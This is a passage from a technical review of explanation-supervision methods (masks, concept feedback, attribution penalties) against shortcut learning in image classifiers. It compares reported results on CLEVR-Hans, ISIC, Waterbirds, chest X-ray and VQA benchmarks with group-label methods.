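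The experiment compared a convolutional network with the paper's own neuro-symbolic model, which first converts the picture into a table of objects and attributes. Both were trained with and without feedback. For the convolutional network, the feedback was a mask over the objects that define the class, and a loss penalized differences between its Grad-CAM map and that mask. For the neuro-symbolic model, the feedback marked the table entries in the true class rule, such as "large" and "cube". CLEVR-Hans7 repeats the experiment with seven classes, four of which have a planted shortcut.

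| Dataset and model | Accuracy with the shortcut intact | Shifted test, labels only | Shifted test, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, convolutional network with masks | 99.6% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans3, neuro-symbolic model with concept feedback | 98.6% | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, convolutional network with masks | 96.1% | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, neuro-symbolic model with concept feedback | 96.9% | 91.0% | 95.0% |

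On CLEVR-Hans3, the masks made the network's heat maps highlight the right objects clearly but had almost no effect on its accuracy, as would be expected if the network was already focusing on the cube and using its colour. The grey cube was indeed its main difficulty, and the metal sphere caused little trouble.

Masks did help on CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the planted shortcuts are weaker there because, with more classes and images, large grey cubes appear more often in images of other classes. Colour alone is then a less reliable guide to the class. The remaining errors may come less from the shortcut than from failing to find the right objects among many, and a mask can teach a model to find them, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

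Several differences other than the type of feedback favour the neuro-symbolic model:

- Its architecture represents objects and attributes separately. Even without feedback it was 11 points more accurate than the convolutional network on the CLEVR-Hans3 test.
- Its pretrained concept module had learned from labels for every object's shape, size, colour, material and position. The convolutional network had no such training, and the comparison does not count those labels as part of the feedback.
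- The feedback was simulated and free of errors. The masks pointed out the relevant objects, while the concept feedback stated the full class rule, which is close to giving the model the answer.

The results are therefore good evidence that concept feedback can correct a shortcut that masks cannot describe. They don't show how much of the 20-point difference in final accuracy between the two models on CLEVR-Hans3 comes from the feedback. Much of the error that remained after feedback came from the concept module. When Stammer and colleagues gave the reasoning module the true table of attributes, accuracy with feedback was nearly perfect.

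#### One rule for the whole dataset

A person who had noticed the problem might give much less information than a full class rule, such as only a rule against using grey. Stammer and colleagues applied this rule to every object in every picture, which raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, a small gain compared with the variation between their five training runs (a standard deviation of 6.5 points with the rule).

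These figures imply that the rule harmed the other two classes. All three classes have the same number of test images, so the overall figure is the average of the three. It rose by only 1.6 points while one class gained 30.5, so the other two must have lost about 13 points on average, from roughly 96% to 83%. This may be because the model had been using "no large grey cube" as evidence for the other classes. A scene from another class can contain a large cube or a large cylinder, and without the colour to go by, the model may have assigned too many of these scenes to the first class.

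### How much of the lost accuracy comes back

The experiments start from different accuracies, so the share of lost accuracy that explanation supervision recovers is easier to compare than the gain in points. This share is $(a_2-a_1)/(a_0-a_1)$, where $a_0$ is accuracy without the harmful shift, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are accuracies on the shifted test after training on labels alone and with explanation supervision, respectively.

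For the decoy experiments, $a_0$ is accuracy on data without decoys. For TravelingBirds, it is the standard network's accuracy on the original photographs. For CLEVR-Hans, it is each model's accuracy after training on labels alone, measured on new pictures that still contain the shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | Supervision | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square, digits or clothing | Masks, input-gradient penalty | All |
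| Grey square, clothing | Masks, HINT | None |
| Background, TravelingBirds | Concepts, joint or independent bottleneck | 32% |
| Object attributes, CLEVR-Hans3 | Masks | 1% |
| Object attributes, CLEVR-Hans3 | Concept feedback | 57% |
| Object attributes, CLEVR-Hans7 | Masks | 41% |
| Object attributes, CLEVR-Hans7 | Concept feedback | 68% |

The share for TravelingBirds is probably too low, because the natural backgrounds in the original photographs help to identify the bird. The results at the extremes are still clear. A mask can completely remove the effect of a small patch if the training objective uses the mask well, but on CLEVR-Hans3 a mask was almost useless against a shortcut based on an attribute of the object. In both experiments that used concepts, they recovered a substantial share but not all of it, partly because the concept predictions are imperfect.

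None of these experiments tests both masks and concepts on the same network against the same shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues' benchmark keeps the images the same and varies the type of shortcut, but a fair comparison of masks and concepts would use background shortcuts, because both kinds of annotation can address a background. CUB already includes masks and concept labels for every photograph.

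## Experiments on photographs and medical scans

Naturally occurring shortcuts are harder to study than planted ones. Researchers may notice one only after training a network, and they often lack pictures in which its link with the label is reversed. Many studies of realistic images therefore edit pictures to create a shifted test set, and some have no shifted test set.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

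ISIC, a large collection of skin-lesion photographs, contains a naturally occurring shortcut. About half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the photographs of cancer do. Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 of these photographs, 2,282 of which showed malignant lesions. They made the masks automatically, using a program that divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose colour was far from a typical light skin tone. This rule would need changing for a collection with more varied skin tones.

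They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layers. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. The F1 score is high only if the network finds most of the cancers and raises few false alarms.

| Training | AUC, pictures without patches | F1, pictures without patches | F1, all pictures |
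|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched pictures left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but leaving the patched pictures out of training, without any explanation loss, achieved more than half of CDEP's gain in F1. The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against the method, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate and kept them from trying many settings.

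AUC on patch-free pictures is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on patches. If a network has learned that a patch means "benign", the missing patch raises the cancer score of every patch-free picture by roughly the same amount. AUC depends only on how the pictures are ranked, which this shift leaves unchanged. F1 can change because it depends on a decision threshold. The best test would use pictures of cancers beside patches, where the shortcut would make the network more likely to miss the cancer, but ISIC has no such pictures.

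*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), a later account of CDEP on ISIC, reports an AUC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.73 on patch-free pictures. The gap between the two papers' CDEP scores is far larger than the gap between CDEP and ordinary training in the earlier paper, so only comparisons within one paper mean much here.

### Sugar beet leaves on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. The leaf samples lay on agar, a nutrient gel, and a hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths for each pixel. The network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%. This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms. Heat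 maps showed that the network was using the agar.

The researchers then masked the background and penalised gradients there, at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 99% to 95%. For a shifted test, they replaced the background with a single constant value per wavelength:

- With the average value of the background, supervision raised accuracy from 81% to 87%.
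- With the average value of the whole picture, it raised accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 82%.

Both fills remove all information from the background, so the gap between 81% and 50% must come from how the uncorrected network responds to a background that was not in its training pictures. At 81%, it could evidently use the leaf as well. The second result therefore partly reflects how much the edited pictures differ from the training pictures, and the smaller gain of 6 points may be the better guide to what the masks achieved.

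Corrections worked less well on ordinary colour pictures of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still based some decisions on the background. Schramowski and colleagues also used the penalty on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which many horse pictures carry a source tag in the lower left corner. The heat maps moved off the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy may have fallen because the network stopped using the tag or because the penalty made it worse at recognising horses. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring accuracy on untagged pictures.

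### Robust training against attribution penalties

Heo and colleagues used a small network of four convolutional layers for both the plant and the ISIC pictures. For the shifted plant test, they filled the background with the average colour of the training set. For ISIC, they measured accuracy separately on benign lesions with a patch, benign lesions without one, and cancers. The worst-group figures for ISIC are the lowest group accuracy in each training run, averaged over runs, so they can be lower than every group's own average.

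| Training | Plants, worst group | ISIC, worst group | ISIC, benign without patch | ISIC, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.8% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 79.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 68.2% | 60.2% | 67.1% | 63.2% |
| CDEP | 54.2% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% |
| Avg-Ex | 64.5% | 55.2% | 62.3% | 71.0% |
| PGD-Ex | 78.5% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 71.7% |
| IBP-Ex | 73.8% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 76.7% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
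| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 80.1% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 68.9% |

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex beat the better of the two attribution penalties by 3 to 10 points of worst-group accuracy. Combining methods gave the best result on each dataset, though adding the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex lowered its result on plants. CDEP did not help on plants. Heo and colleagues suggest that their different network and metric may explain why CDEP also did worse than they expected on ISIC.

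The last two columns make the ISIC gains less impressive. Every method that improved accuracy on patch-free benign lesions also missed more cancers. Ordinary training missed about 20% of them, the best combination 30% and CDEP 38%. Averaging the two columns gives 67.8% for ordinary training, 70.0% for PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty, 67.2% for CDEP and 65.2% for the gradient penalty alone. So most of the improvement in the worst group trades false alarms for missed cancers, as one would expect if the shortcut mainly shifts the scores of all patch-free pictures together. Moving the ordinary network's decision threshold might have given similar results without any masks.

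Their third realistic dataset was a six-class subset of Salient-ImageNet, which provides masks of relevant and irrelevant regions for ImageNet photographs. They measured the network's sensitivity to noise in the relevant region relative to the irrelevant one, where a higher score is better. The score rose from 47.9 with ordinary training to 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with PGD-Ex and 65.0 with both. Ordinary accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty, 93.8% with PGD-Ex and 94.6% with both.

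### Radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays

In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four kinds of network on VinDr-CXR, a set of 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so they computed a separate Grad-CAM map for each and penalised the share of its strongest values that fell outside the boxes for that abnormality. The share of the whole map inside the right boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%, depending on the network. The weakest penalty they tried produced most of the rise.

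Classification changed much less. F1 over all decisions rose by 0.002, 0.016 and 0.037 in three networks and fell by 0.014 in the fourth. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so differences of this size could be chance. The results are strong evidence that boxes can move heat maps, but Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that this is not evidence of faithfulness. The results also provide no evidence about robustness, because the test X-rays come from the same pool as the training set.

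Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, compared a loss that uses human annotation with one that needs none and instead discourages the network from attending to the same places for different diseases. They used X-rays from 3,578 patients, with outlines of four conditions, and trained each version five times. AUC was 88.1% without either loss, 88.4% with human annotation alone, and 89.3% both with the annotation-free loss alone and with the two together. Adding human annotation to the annotation-free loss therefore did not improve AUC, but it raised F1 from 67.6% to 69.4%, about one standard deviation. Their robustness test adds random noise to the images, which does not break any particular shortcut. Viviano and colleagues did build a shifted test for chest X-rays.

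### Removing the background's contribution

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of ways to use the same masks. Like Simpson and colleagues, Setpal and Liu use differences between logits instead of single logits, but for any number of classes.

Let $C_{k,i}$ be the amount that location $i$ adds to the correct class's lead over class $k$. The ordinary label loss is $\log\sum_k\exp(-\sum_i C_{k,i})$. Their loss changes only the background terms:

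$$\ell=\log\sum_k\exp\Big(-\sum_{i\in\text{object}}C_{k,i}+\sum_{i\in\text{background}}|C_{k,i}|\Big).$$

Any contribution from the background now counts against the right answer, even when it favours that answer. For the waterbird over water in the two-feature model, the bird adds 0.2 to the lead and the water adds 2. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the new loss is 1.95, so relying on the water no longer reduces the loss.

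Setpal and Liu measured accuracy under changed backgrounds on three of their four datasets. Waterbirds-100 is a version of Waterbirds with every training bird in its usual habitat. Spawrious contains AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in various settings. ImageNet-BG replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Segmentation programs supplied the masks for Spawrious and ImageNet. All figures are for a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, modified to give finer maps.

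| Training | Waterbirds-100, usual backgrounds | Waterbirds-100, shifted | Spawrious, hardest version | ImageNet-BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 98.5% | 38.4% | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| Energy loss on attribution | 96.3% | 51.5% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| GALS (Grad-CAM pulled towards the mask) | 97.4% | 63.2% | 84.1% | 75.2% |
| Foreground-only pictures | 92.3% | 64.4% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
| Causal Feature Alignment (masks alter inputs or internal features) | 93.1% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 73.5% |
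| Setpal and Liu's loss | 94.4% | 79.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% |

The method improves on ordinary training by 41 points on the bird composites of Waterbirds-100, 9 on the generated dogs and 2 on ImageNet-BG, where it also lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by about 1 point. The size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on how extreme the shortcut is. The method clearly outperforms Causal Feature Alignment on the generated dogs and ImageNet-BG, but its lead on Waterbirds-100 is within the variation between three runs. Its loss function relies on the spatial layout of convolutional networks and does not extend naturally to transformers.

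### Other signals than masks

Three recent methods leave out masks drawn by people, and they differ in what replaces them.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own predictions to select which regions to hide. For a picture of a goose, the procedure searches for regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a similar class, such as a coot. It fills those regions with blurred or averaged content and trains the network to still predict "goose". With an image model from CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions, accuracy rose by 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. These gains are large, but the method has no information about which regions are relevant, so it may hide the goose's head as readily as the pond. It also trains the network to use more of the available cues, which could include a second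 shortcut.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used frozen language models in two ways. The explicit version takes one written description per class and trains the image features to have the same pattern of similarities as the descriptions. The implicit version inserts a block of a language model between the image network and the classifier. On Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with the explicit version and 20.2% with the implicit one. On a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the training set had mostly blond women and non-blond men. Accuracy on non-blond women rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with the explicit version and 53.8% with the implicit one. The implicit version did better on both datasets although it received no class descriptions, so a person's account of the relevant evidence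 can't explain its gain. Both versions still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land, which means they still depended mostly on the background.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used clean examples instead of annotations. They trained a teacher network on the 20% of the data that did not contain the shortcut. A student network then learned from the remaining 80%, which did contain it, while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers and at the output. The images were real X-rays and skin photographs, but the shortcuts were artificial, either a small square or faint noise over the whole image. A mask could not separate this noise from the rest of the image.

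When noise predicted a collapsed lung perfectly in the training X-rays, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46 on X-rays from another hospital. The student reached 0.73, and a network trained entirely on clean data reached 0.74. For skin photographs with noise, the student's AUC on a second collection was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training and 0.68 for clean training. That collection provided only 138 test pictures, so the student's lead over clean training may be due to chance.

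The need for clean data is a real drawback. If a square appears in the image of every sick patient in the main dataset, someone has to find images of sick patients without squares for the teacher. This is close to requiring group labels for a fifth of the data.

### Group labels on the same benchmarks

Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the worst group's loss, needs a group label on every training picture. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) need group labels only on a smaller set. They train a network in the usual way, then replace its last layer with one fitted on data in which all groups are equally common.

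This works because the network has usually learned the relevant features already. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, the last layer was giving the background too much weight. Their ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test pictures, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a network trained without any pictures of birds in the wrong habitat, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

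| Training on Waterbirds | Annotation used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 74.9% |
| Foreground-only pictures | Masks | 75.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels, only to choose settings | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Group labels on all training pictures | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels on the validation set | 92.9% |

These figures all come from Kirichenko and colleagues. Just Train Twice trains one network, uses its behaviour to guess which pictures are exceptions to the shortcut, and gives those pictures more weight when training a second. Even with perfect masks, the network trained on birds against grey scored 95.5% on grey test pictures but only 75.2% on the original ones. As with the constant fill in the two-feature model, the network had never had to learn to ignore a real background.

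Varied backgrounds do better, but the available result also uses group labels. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses Group DRO to train on copies with generated backgrounds, which gives 89.6%. Adding a stage that trains the network to represent copies of the same bird alike gives 92.5%. Neither figure improves on last-layer retraining.

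Group labels are therefore the better choice on Waterbirds when the training data contain all four groups and someone has labelled them. They also help on natural photographs. In CelebA, where blond men make up 1% of the pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy for predicting hair colour rises from 46.9% to 88.9% with Group DRO and to 88.3% with last-layer retraining. Which of these two methods does better varies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that Group DRO generally corrects more strongly on training sets of about 800 pictures, though it takes longer and can lower accuracy on the common groups.

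On Heo and colleagues' data, the best combinations of methods using masks scored 80.1% on plants and 67.5% on ISIC, compared with 58.0% and 58.5% for group DRO. But the groups they define for the plants are just the two classes, which carry no information about the agar. Group DRO can give more weight to exceptions only if the data contain some, and ISIC has no cancers with patches. Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to group DRO because masks carry more information.

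Boland and colleagues trained networks on X-rays with a square in a fixed place that agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of images. They compared the share of sick patients each network found when the square agreed with the diagnosis and when it did not. The difference was 91 percentage points with ordinary training, 98 with Group DRO, 95 with Just Train Twice and 9 with their own method. Group DRO may have done poorly because the square disagreed with the diagnosis in so few X-rays. Boland and colleagues also used the recommended settings for the other methods without tuning them, and they did not test last-layer retraining, which could have used the same clean pictures as their method.

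Explanation supervision thus has its clearest advantage when exceptions are missing or unlabelled. On Waterbirds-100, where group labels add nothing to the class labels, Setpal and Liu's loss reached 79.1% on shifted pictures. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 58.0% on the same dataset for CVaR DRO, which gives more weight to difficult examples without using group labels. The gap of 21 points is wide, although the two metrics differ slightly.

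Masks can also be used to create the missing exceptions, photographs that break the usual link between object and background. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs whose objects and backgrounds had been recombined at random. Its accuracy on new recombined photographs rose well above the original 86%, and its accuracy on unedited ones fell only slightly.

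There is less evidence that concepts help on images with realistic backgrounds. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a concept-based classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds test pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.5%, and 78.1% when it received only the segments it had kept as foreground. The classifier evidently still used the background, even though its concepts were linked to regions.

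### Composites and pretrained networks

Waterbirds is the dataset used most in these comparisons, and its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The edges, lighting and scale of a pasted bird may make it easier or harder to separate from its background than a bird in a natural photograph. Spawrious images are generated, ImageNet-BG has edited backgrounds, and Boland and colleagues added their shortcuts to real scans. The patches in ISIC, the agar behind the leaves and the hair colours in CelebA were present in the original photographs, although the shifted plant tests are artificial.

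Reported worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds also varies, from Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% to Kirichenko and colleagues' 74.9%, so a method that gains 15 points over the lower baseline may only match the higher one. Most papers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but Gowda and colleagues probably did not, judging by their much lower baseline of 12.5% on waterbirds over land.

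Stronger pretraining can close nearly all of the gap. *$A^2$* (2026) reports 94.9% worst-group accuracy using only the centre of each picture and the 1.1-billion-parameter version of DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. Group DRO reached 91.4%, and Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 95.5% with the background removed. The comparison is loose because the paper lists only the older methods as trained on Waterbirds. The crop also matters, because the birds in Waterbirds tend to be in the middle of the picture, so a central crop works as a rough mask that no annotator had to draw. With the smallest DINOv2 model, central crops gave 78.7% and random crops 32.4%.

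## Tests of whether the supervision changes what a model relies on

Accuracy on a shifted test shows whether supervision helped, but not why. The network may now rely on the right evidence, or the extra loss term may have acted as a general regulariser. The network's heat maps can also improve while its predictions stay the same. Researchers tell these cases apart by measuring explanations and behaviour on the same models, or by repeating the training with deliberately wrong annotations.

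### X-rays with the shortcut reversed

Viviano and colleagues tested the common assumption that networks with better heat maps generalise better. Using chest X-rays, they linked the diagnosis to an irrelevant feature in the training set and reversed that link in the test set.

In one experiment, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. The validation and test sets had the opposite proportions. A network that recognised only the centre would have a test AUC of 0.10, below the 0.50 of random guessing, because it would rank most healthy patients above most sick ones. Another experiment similarly linked pneumonia to the view, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or from the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia patients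 had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other.

For the heart, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks trained on these two collections had often responded to the patient's shoulder. For pneumonia, the mask was a box around each affected region. To score a heat map, Viviano and colleagues selected its highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area the two covered. The overlaps below are for input gradients in networks trained with the link.

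| Training | Heart, AUC without a link | Heart, AUC with the link reversed | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC without a link | Pneumonia, AUC with the link reversed | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked copies only | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Discriminator | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
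| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart images, training on masked copies gave the best AUC under the shift, although the AUC varied widely over ten runs (standard deviation 0.09). The trained network's heat maps were no better than the ordinary network's, and on average they highlighted the shoulder even more. ActDiff, which matches activations between the full and the masked image, improved the overlap far more than masked training did, but improved the AUC less.

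In the pneumonia results, greater overlap with the boxes did not mean higher AUC. Viviano and colleagues found that ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap fell under all three attribution methods they used, including input gradients. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC only reached chance level, so a doctor choosing between the two networks by their heat maps would have picked the worse classifier.

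Ross and colleagues' penalty did not help in either experiment, possibly because a two-class network can lower this penalty by becoming less confident, without changing how it ranks patients.

Heat maps did track generalisation in an artificial task, where networks had to tell one cross from two and a small box in a corner revealed the answer. The shortcut in that task was separable from the crosses, but the view of an X-ray changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders, so a box around the diseased area still contains some of the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues add that a network can learn a filter from features inside the mask, and that the same filter may respond to similar features outside it.

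When the training data contained no link, no method improved AUC by more than 0.01, and several lowered it. Training on masked copies left pneumonia detection at chance, possibly because only the sick patients had boxes, so the shape of the scrambled area could have revealed the diagnosis. ActDiff's AUC for the heart fell to 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some of its runs must have failed badly.

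In both experiments, ActDiff also scored higher when its training data contained the shortcut than when it didn't, which is hard to attribute to the masks. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on validation data in which the link between the shortcut and the label was already reversed, and this may have favoured ActDiff. They also caution that their datasets were small and their shifts extreme.

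### Four measures on one benchmark

Dembinsky and colleagues controlled whether the shortcut was separable. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and varied each item's size, angle and position. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, the class of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, and in 10% of the shifted test images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

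They tested four objectives separately: training on foreground-only copies, training for low confidence when the foreground is missing, penalising attribution outside the mask, and aligning attribution with the mask. For each trained network, they measured accuracy on the shifted test and three other quantities.

Reliance was the accuracy on images that showed only the clothing, minus the accuracy on images that showed only the shortcut. Plausibility was the share of the total attribution that fell on the clothing. For faithfulness, they replaced pixels step by step, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order, and checked after each step whether the network still made its original prediction. The score is

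$$\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3,$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the prediction survives $i$ steps of removing the most relevant pixels first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the least relevant pixels first. The score is high if the prediction collapses quickly when the highlighted pixels go and survives when the others go. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps. With 20 steps, the tenth counts only 0.17 times as much as the first.

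The table shows results for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained from scratch. A pretrained transformer showed the same overall pattern but had less room to improve.

| Objective | Accuracy under shift | Reliance on the clothing | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground-only copies | Clear gains for squares and for strong background shortcuts, weaker for colour casts | Clearest increase | Modest increase | Often falls |
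| Low confidence without the foreground | Rarely improves | Unclear, since accuracy on the clothing often falls too | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Attribution penalty or alignment | Small and inconsistent gains | Small and inconsistent increase | Largest increase | Rises for some gradient-based maps |

Foreground-only copies raised accuracy under shift by up to 4.8 points on average. The two attribution losses raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points but increased plausibility by up to 14. Even these accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each loss's weight by accuracy on the shifted test.

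The reliance measure favours foreground-only training, which uses the same kind of image as the clothing-only test, down to the fill colour. Better accuracy on that test could partly come from having trained on similar images. The higher accuracy on the shifted test is stronger evidence, because those images have real backgrounds. Foreground-only training achieved almost nothing on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, but they replaced the ordinary images with foreground-only copies, while Dembinsky and colleagues trained on both.

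They explain the attribution results by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it directly. Agreement with a mask may be a fair sign of good reasoning in a network that wasn't trained to agree, but after such training it mostly reflects the training. The improvement also carried over better to other gradient-based maps than to methods such as LIME, which alter the image and measure how the output changes. If the network itself had changed as much as its gradient-based maps did, those other methods should have shown a larger improvement.

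A more specific reason is that both attribution losses here use normalised maps, so a network can lower the loss without responding any less to the shortcut. Ross and colleagues' unnormalised penalty does not allow this, so the results do not rule out attribution penalties in general.

Faithfulness scores did not show which networks had improved. When the square matched the class in 95% of training images, combining all four objectives raised accuracy under shift, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but faithfulness fell for the explanation methods tested. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the maps towards the clothing faster than it moved the predictions. An ordinary network can score high on faithfulness while relying entirely on a shortcut, because its map highlights the square it uses.

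The benchmark is synthetic, and all the attribution losses used input gradients during training. Dembinsky and colleagues did not tune the combined objective as a whole, so it may perform better than they found. They do not reject attribution losses where the annotation has a firm causal basis, and they cite crack-detection work that derived the target map from the physical stress around the crack tip.

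### Wrong cues in visual question answering

A simple control is to train with annotations that contain no useful information. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did this for networks that answer questions about images. Such networks can often guess correctly from the question alone, for example by answering "white" to "what colour" questions if that was the usual answer in training. The VQA-CP v2 dataset makes this shortcut unreliable by changing how common each answer is between training and test.

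Earlier papers had reported gains of 8 to 10 points on it for two methods, HINT and SCR. HINT trains the network to rank image regions by importance in the same order as people do. SCR penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated both methods with the human importance scores inverted, so that the networks learned to focus on the irrelevant regions, and then with random scores.

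| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without any cues, accuracy was 40.1%. The differences between human, inverted and random cues were not statistically significant, and the networks got mostly the same questions right and wrong whichever cues they had received. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the cues and added a loss that pulls the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying this loss to 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

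They conclude that these methods work by weakening what the network has learned about which answers are common. With HINT and human cues, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQA v2, where the same answers are common in the training questions and the new ones, accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Human cues made the networks somewhat better at finding the relevant regions, but even then only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

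The shortcut in these experiments is in the words of the question, while the cues mark regions of the picture and don't indicate which words to ignore. Using the right region might help the network answer without the shortcut, but nothing in the annotation prevents it from still using the shortcut.

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS partly in reply and ran the same control. To make shifted tests from three datasets, they grouped questions by their opening words and split each group unevenly between training and test sets. One of their baselines needs no annotation because it trains on copies of the inputs with randomly chosen features removed.

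| Accuracy on the shifted test | CLEVR-XAI (generated scenes) | GQA (photographs) | VQA-HAT (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random features removed | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, human or ground-truth annotations | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS with random annotations did worse than training on labels alone, so the content of the annotations mattered here. But some of the gain did not depend on the annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, training on copies of the inputs that kept only the relevant features added 4.1 points, while training on copies with random features removed added 2.3. The full VisFIS method added only 1.1 points for LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model.

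Ying and colleagues found alignment with the mask the most useful single objective on CLEVR-XAI, adding 4.8 points, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues found it weak. The difference may be due to the inputs, because Ying and colleagues' networks receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and alignment can help a network pick the right object from a list. Alignment did not have to suppress a visual shortcut, since the shift was again in the questions.

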